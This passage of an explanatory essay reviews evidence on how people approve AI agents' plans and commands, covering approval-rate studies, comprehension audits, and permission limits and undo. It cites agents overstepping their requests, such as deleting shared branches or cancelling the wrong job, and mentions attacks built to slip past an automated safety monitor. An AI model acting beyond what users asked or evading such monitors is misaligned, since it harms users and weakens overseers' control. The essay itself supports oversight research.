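Involving people made little difference on average because it helped with some tasks and hurt with others. The currency plan put both of the transactions the user wanted in a single step, but the agent carried out only one action per step, so it left one out. Splitting the step would have fixed this, but few people noticed the problem. The alarm plan was already correct, and people who could edit it did worse than people who couldn't. The trip plan was fine, but the agent tended to choose an itinerary that didn't match the request. People who could correct its actions sometimes caught this.

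The participants also said whether they trusted each plan to produce a correct result. Among those who couldn't edit the plans, 79% to 97% trusted the flawed ones, depending on the task and the group. He and colleagues count trust in any flawed plan as misplaced, which seems harsh for the credit card bill, because the agent usually paid it correctly anyway. The currency plan is better evidence of misplaced trust, because at least 80% of these participants trusted it and it never worked for any of them.

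Being able to edit the plans didn't significantly improve people's judgement of them, but it made the work more mentally demanding and left people less confident in the plans. One participant wrote, "I mostly left the default plans (they looked fine)."

The agent ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, which is far weaker than current models, so its error rates are weak evidence about today's agents. People may still trust a tidy list of steps just as readily. If newer agents write correct plans more often, people have fewer flaws to fix and more good plans that they could spoil. The remaining flaws may also be harder to notice than a step that combines two transactions.

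A smaller study of Magentic-UI gives a better idea of what people do with a plan. Twelve people spent an hour with the agent and ran three tasks at once, including ordering a pizza and comparing aquarium ticket prices. Seven edited plans to add their own preferences. Their checks of the results ranged from reading all the code to a quick glance. One participant noticed that the agent was taking ticket prices from an unofficial website and decided to trust it anyway.

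Mozannar and colleagues also replaced the user with a language model on 162 test questions. The agent answered 30.3% correctly alone and 51.9% with a simulated user who had notes on how to solve each question. Part of the gain came from the 18% of questions where the agent gave no answer and the simulated user supplied one. The result suggests how much a well-informed user could add, but the participants in *Plan-Then-Execute* had no such notes.

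### How often people say yes

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users approve 93% of requests to run commands or change files. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the figure at 97%. However, users reject 39% of whole plans.

A high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. If one request in 100 were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would still approve 99% of requests. The rejection rate for plans is also hard to interpret, because users have to reject a plan to ask for any change, even a different server name. The figures suggest that people engage more with plans than with single commands, but not that they catch more of the dangerous ones.

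Anthropic tested this more directly with 1,053 paid software testers, who worked on a coding task and approved or rejected the agent's requests as they came up. Partway through, the researchers replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. Approving the command had no effect. The testers knew that someone was evaluating them but not that the study was about approvals.

Only 143 of them, or 13.6%, rejected the dangerous command. They rejected about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. This is the complacency that Arbital warned about.

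Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The testers caught six of the 116 that it let through, so having both review every command would have raised the total only to 943, or 89.6%.

Anthropic carried out this study to justify a change to its own product. The testers weren't working on their own projects, and people who had something to lose might have been more careful. The experiment also covered only single commands, so it doesn't show how many testers would have noticed a dangerous step in a plan. Still, the gap between 13.6% and 89% is large, and the dangerous commands weren't subtle.

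Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence, because users chose their own mode and may have chosen manual approval for riskier work. An AI model also did the grading.

Many users avoid approval requests. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips nearly all of them, and about half of active users have told the agent never to ask about certain commands. An approval step that people find tiresome may therefore protect them even less than the experiment suggests.

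### More work than people can read

A plan is usually much shorter than the work it leads to, so reviewing the plan is quicker. But someone who approves a plan for a new program hasn't checked the program. Suppose a developer spends five hours a day reviewing 20 changes, at 15 minutes each. If agents double the number of changes, the developer has to review for ten hours a day or spend seven and a half minutes on each change.

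*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) argues that the amount of AI output may overwhelm reviewers long before its difficulty does. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all report that AI writes at least 75% of their new code. Bodkin and colleagues found that the amount of code in leading open-source AI projects had grown while reviewers wrote fewer comments per line, and far fewer still on code from automated accounts. Comments are only a rough measure of attention, because a reviewer may read good code carefully and have nothing to add.

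Reviewers may also lose some of the knowledge they need. Bodkin and colleagues cite randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin in which developers who used AI while learning a new programming library understood the library less well and, on average, weren't significantly faster. Daniel Selsam, an OpenAI researcher, has written that he barely looks at raw code any more.

The remedy that Bodkin and colleagues propose is to test whether the people who approve AI research understand it. A *comprehension audit* would work like this:

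1. Independent auditors follow a laboratory's work and pick out a contribution, such as an experiment or a change to how a model is trained.
2. The people responsible for it explain it to the auditors without help from AI. Between them they need a thorough understanding of its design, what the code does and how they carried out the work. They also need to be familiar with the findings, but they don't have to explain things about AI models that nobody in the industry understands.
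3. If they fail, they stop developing the contribution, along with any release that depends on it, until they have fixed the problem.
4. If a team fails repeatedly, it loses its permission to release anything and has to withdraw the affected releases.

Auditors can't examine everything, but they can detect a bad habit from a small sample. If a team doesn't understand one in ten of its contributions, a random audit of 20 contributions has an 88% chance of including at least one of these. If the team doesn't understand one in 1,000, the chance is 2%. Audits are therefore useful for keeping reviewers competent, but are unlikely to find a single disastrous plan.

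The main evidence that audits would change people's behaviour is indirect. Bodkin and colleagues cite a 1996 study by Mosier and others, in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked more and relied less on automation. Contributors might prepare for an audit by having an AI system explain the work to them, but they would still have learned what they were meant to if they could then answer the auditor's questions without help.

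### When the agent does something else

Even a careful reviewer who understands the plan can only approve what the plan contains. The actions that follow may be different.

Suppose an administrator asks an AI agent to free up space on an old server. At 10:00, the agent lists a folder and finds 40 outdated backups. Its plan is to "delete the 40 old backups in the archive folder". The administrator reads the list, sees nothing important and approves the plan at 10:05. At 10:20, a colleague moves the company's only copy of last year's invoices into the same folder. At 10:30, the agent runs a command that deletes everything in the folder, including the invoices.

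The administrator checked the list correctly, and the agent did only what it had described. But the administrator had approved deleting 40 files, and the command deleted 41. Computer security specialists call this a "time-of-check to time-of-use" problem. It occurs whenever something can change between a check and the action that relies on it.

One fix is to make the approval apply only to specific files. The plan would record each file's name and a fingerprint, which is a short code calculated from the file's contents. Just before deleting a file, a program would calculate the fingerprint again and skip any file whose name and fingerprint weren't on the approved list. This would save the invoices, as well as a file that somebody had updated under the same name.

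This wouldn't help if the files stayed the same but became more important. If the main server's disk failed at 10:25, one of the 40 old backups might become the only copy of the customer records. To catch this, the plan would also have to state its assumptions, such as "a newer backup of every file exists", and the program would have to check them again before deleting anything.

The plan can also leave out something important. For example, "Delete the old backups" leaves out the fact that another office uses the same folder. Anthropic keeps a record of cases in which its agents went too far. In one, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (separate versions of a project's code). The user may have meant only the copies on their own computer, but the agent tried to delete branches on the shared server. In another, a user said "cancel my job", and the agent picked the job with the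 most similar name, though that job could have belonged to someone else.

The agent may also change its plan after a failure. If it can't delete a backup because a program is using the file, it might stop the program and try again. The administrator who approved the deletion never considered whether stopping the program was safe. Such changes may be common. Magentic-UI made a new plan in 52.9% of its attempts at a set of difficult web puzzles, where it could tell that it hadn't yet succeeded.

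*Plan-Then-Execute* examined 717 cases in which the final plan was entirely correct. In 235 of them, about a third, the result was still wrong. In about half of those failures, the agent chose the right action but got a detail wrong, such as a date or an amount. In most of the others, it failed to produce a valid action. Newer agents presumably make fewer such mistakes, but the study shows that checking a plan is no substitute for checking its execution.

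AI reviewers can also mistake one approval for another. Anthropic tested an earlier version of auto mode on 52 real actions that had gone beyond what users wanted, and it missed 17% of them. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewing model had recognised the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said or approved earlier as consent for the action. The sample is too small for a precise rate, but the results suggest that working out what an approval covers is harder than recognising a dangerous command.

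### Approving limits instead of steps

If people can't review every step, they can decide in advance what the agent may do. An administrator might let it delete files in the archive folder but nowhere else, and forbid it to send data outside the company. Magentic-UI lets users list the websites the agent may visit, and the agent has to ask before visiting any others. In Claude Code, users can forbid particular actions in every mode. Its auto mode also blocks actions that go beyond the request or that affect systems the user hasn't marked as trusted.

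In auto mode, the reviewing model receives the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't use a persuasive explanation to get a bad command approved.

This approach has the most evidence behind it, although nearly all of it comes from Anthropic. Auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the experiment with testers, and only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions in the earlier tests. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, then tested it with attacks written to be hard to catch. The share of these attacks that it missed fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic made improvements.

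But limits can't catch mistakes that fall within them. The administrator's rules would have allowed the agent to delete the invoices, because they were in the archive folder. Whoever sets the limits also has to predict what the agent will need. If the limits are too tight, the agent keeps asking for exceptions, and the user is soon back to approving one request after another. Auto mode also encourages the agent to keep working rather than stop to ask what the user meant, and asking might have helped with the old branches.

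A limit that exists only as an instruction works only if the agent follows it. If an agent doesn't reliably follow instructions, approving a plan that says "use only the archive folder" gives little protection. It would be safer to run the agent from an account that can't open any other folder.

Companies are nevertheless giving up step-by-step approval. In October 2026, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most of its other Claude apps too. Anthropic still advises people to review the agent's actions themselves when the agent makes high-stakes changes to systems a business depends on.

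### Asking again, and being able to undo

The most direct response to an agent changing its plan is to have the user approve the new one. Magentic-UI does this whenever it replans, and some participants in the study liked that it adapted when it ran into errors. But three of the 12 found it excessive to ask for a change and then have to approve that same change. Six thought the agent shouldn't have needed permission to put something in a shopping cart. Several also wanted to answer a request by changing the plan, because the agent let them say only yes or no.

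These are opinions from a one-hour session, and the study didn't measure whether fresh approval prevented any harm. The experiment with 1,053 testers is a reason to use fresh approval sparingly, since people paid less attention the more requests they had seen. An agent could make each request much easier to judge by showing only what has changed, such as "The folder now contains one more file, invoices-2025", instead of a new list of 41 files. This would work well for the invoices, but less well for the failed disk, where the list stays the same.

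If some mistakes will get through anyway, it helps to be able to undo them. Claude Code saves the state of the files it edits before each of the user's messages, and the user can go back to any of the last 100 saved points. This is a weaker form of the abortable plans discussed earlier, because it restores files but not everything else the agent has affected. According to Anthropic's documentation, it covers changes made with the agent's editing tools, but not files that the agent changes or deletes by running a command. It also usually doesn't restore edits made by helper agents.

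The command that deleted the invoices would fall into one of these gaps. The administrator would do better to have the agent move old backups to a holding folder and have a separate program erase them after 30 days. The colleague would then have a month to notice that the invoices were missing, but the company would have to wait that month to get its disk space back.

In *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, Zhu and Cai (2026) recommend, as a rule of thumb, giving an agent more freedom only where there is evidence that its authority is limited, that people can detect its failures and that they can recover safely. In the research they reviewed, the evidence that agents can now act in more places was more convincing than the evidence that people can verify what agents did or recover when something goes wrong. Recovery is also much easier for files than for most other things. If the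 agent had emailed the invoices to the wrong customers, restoring the folder wouldn't have got them back.
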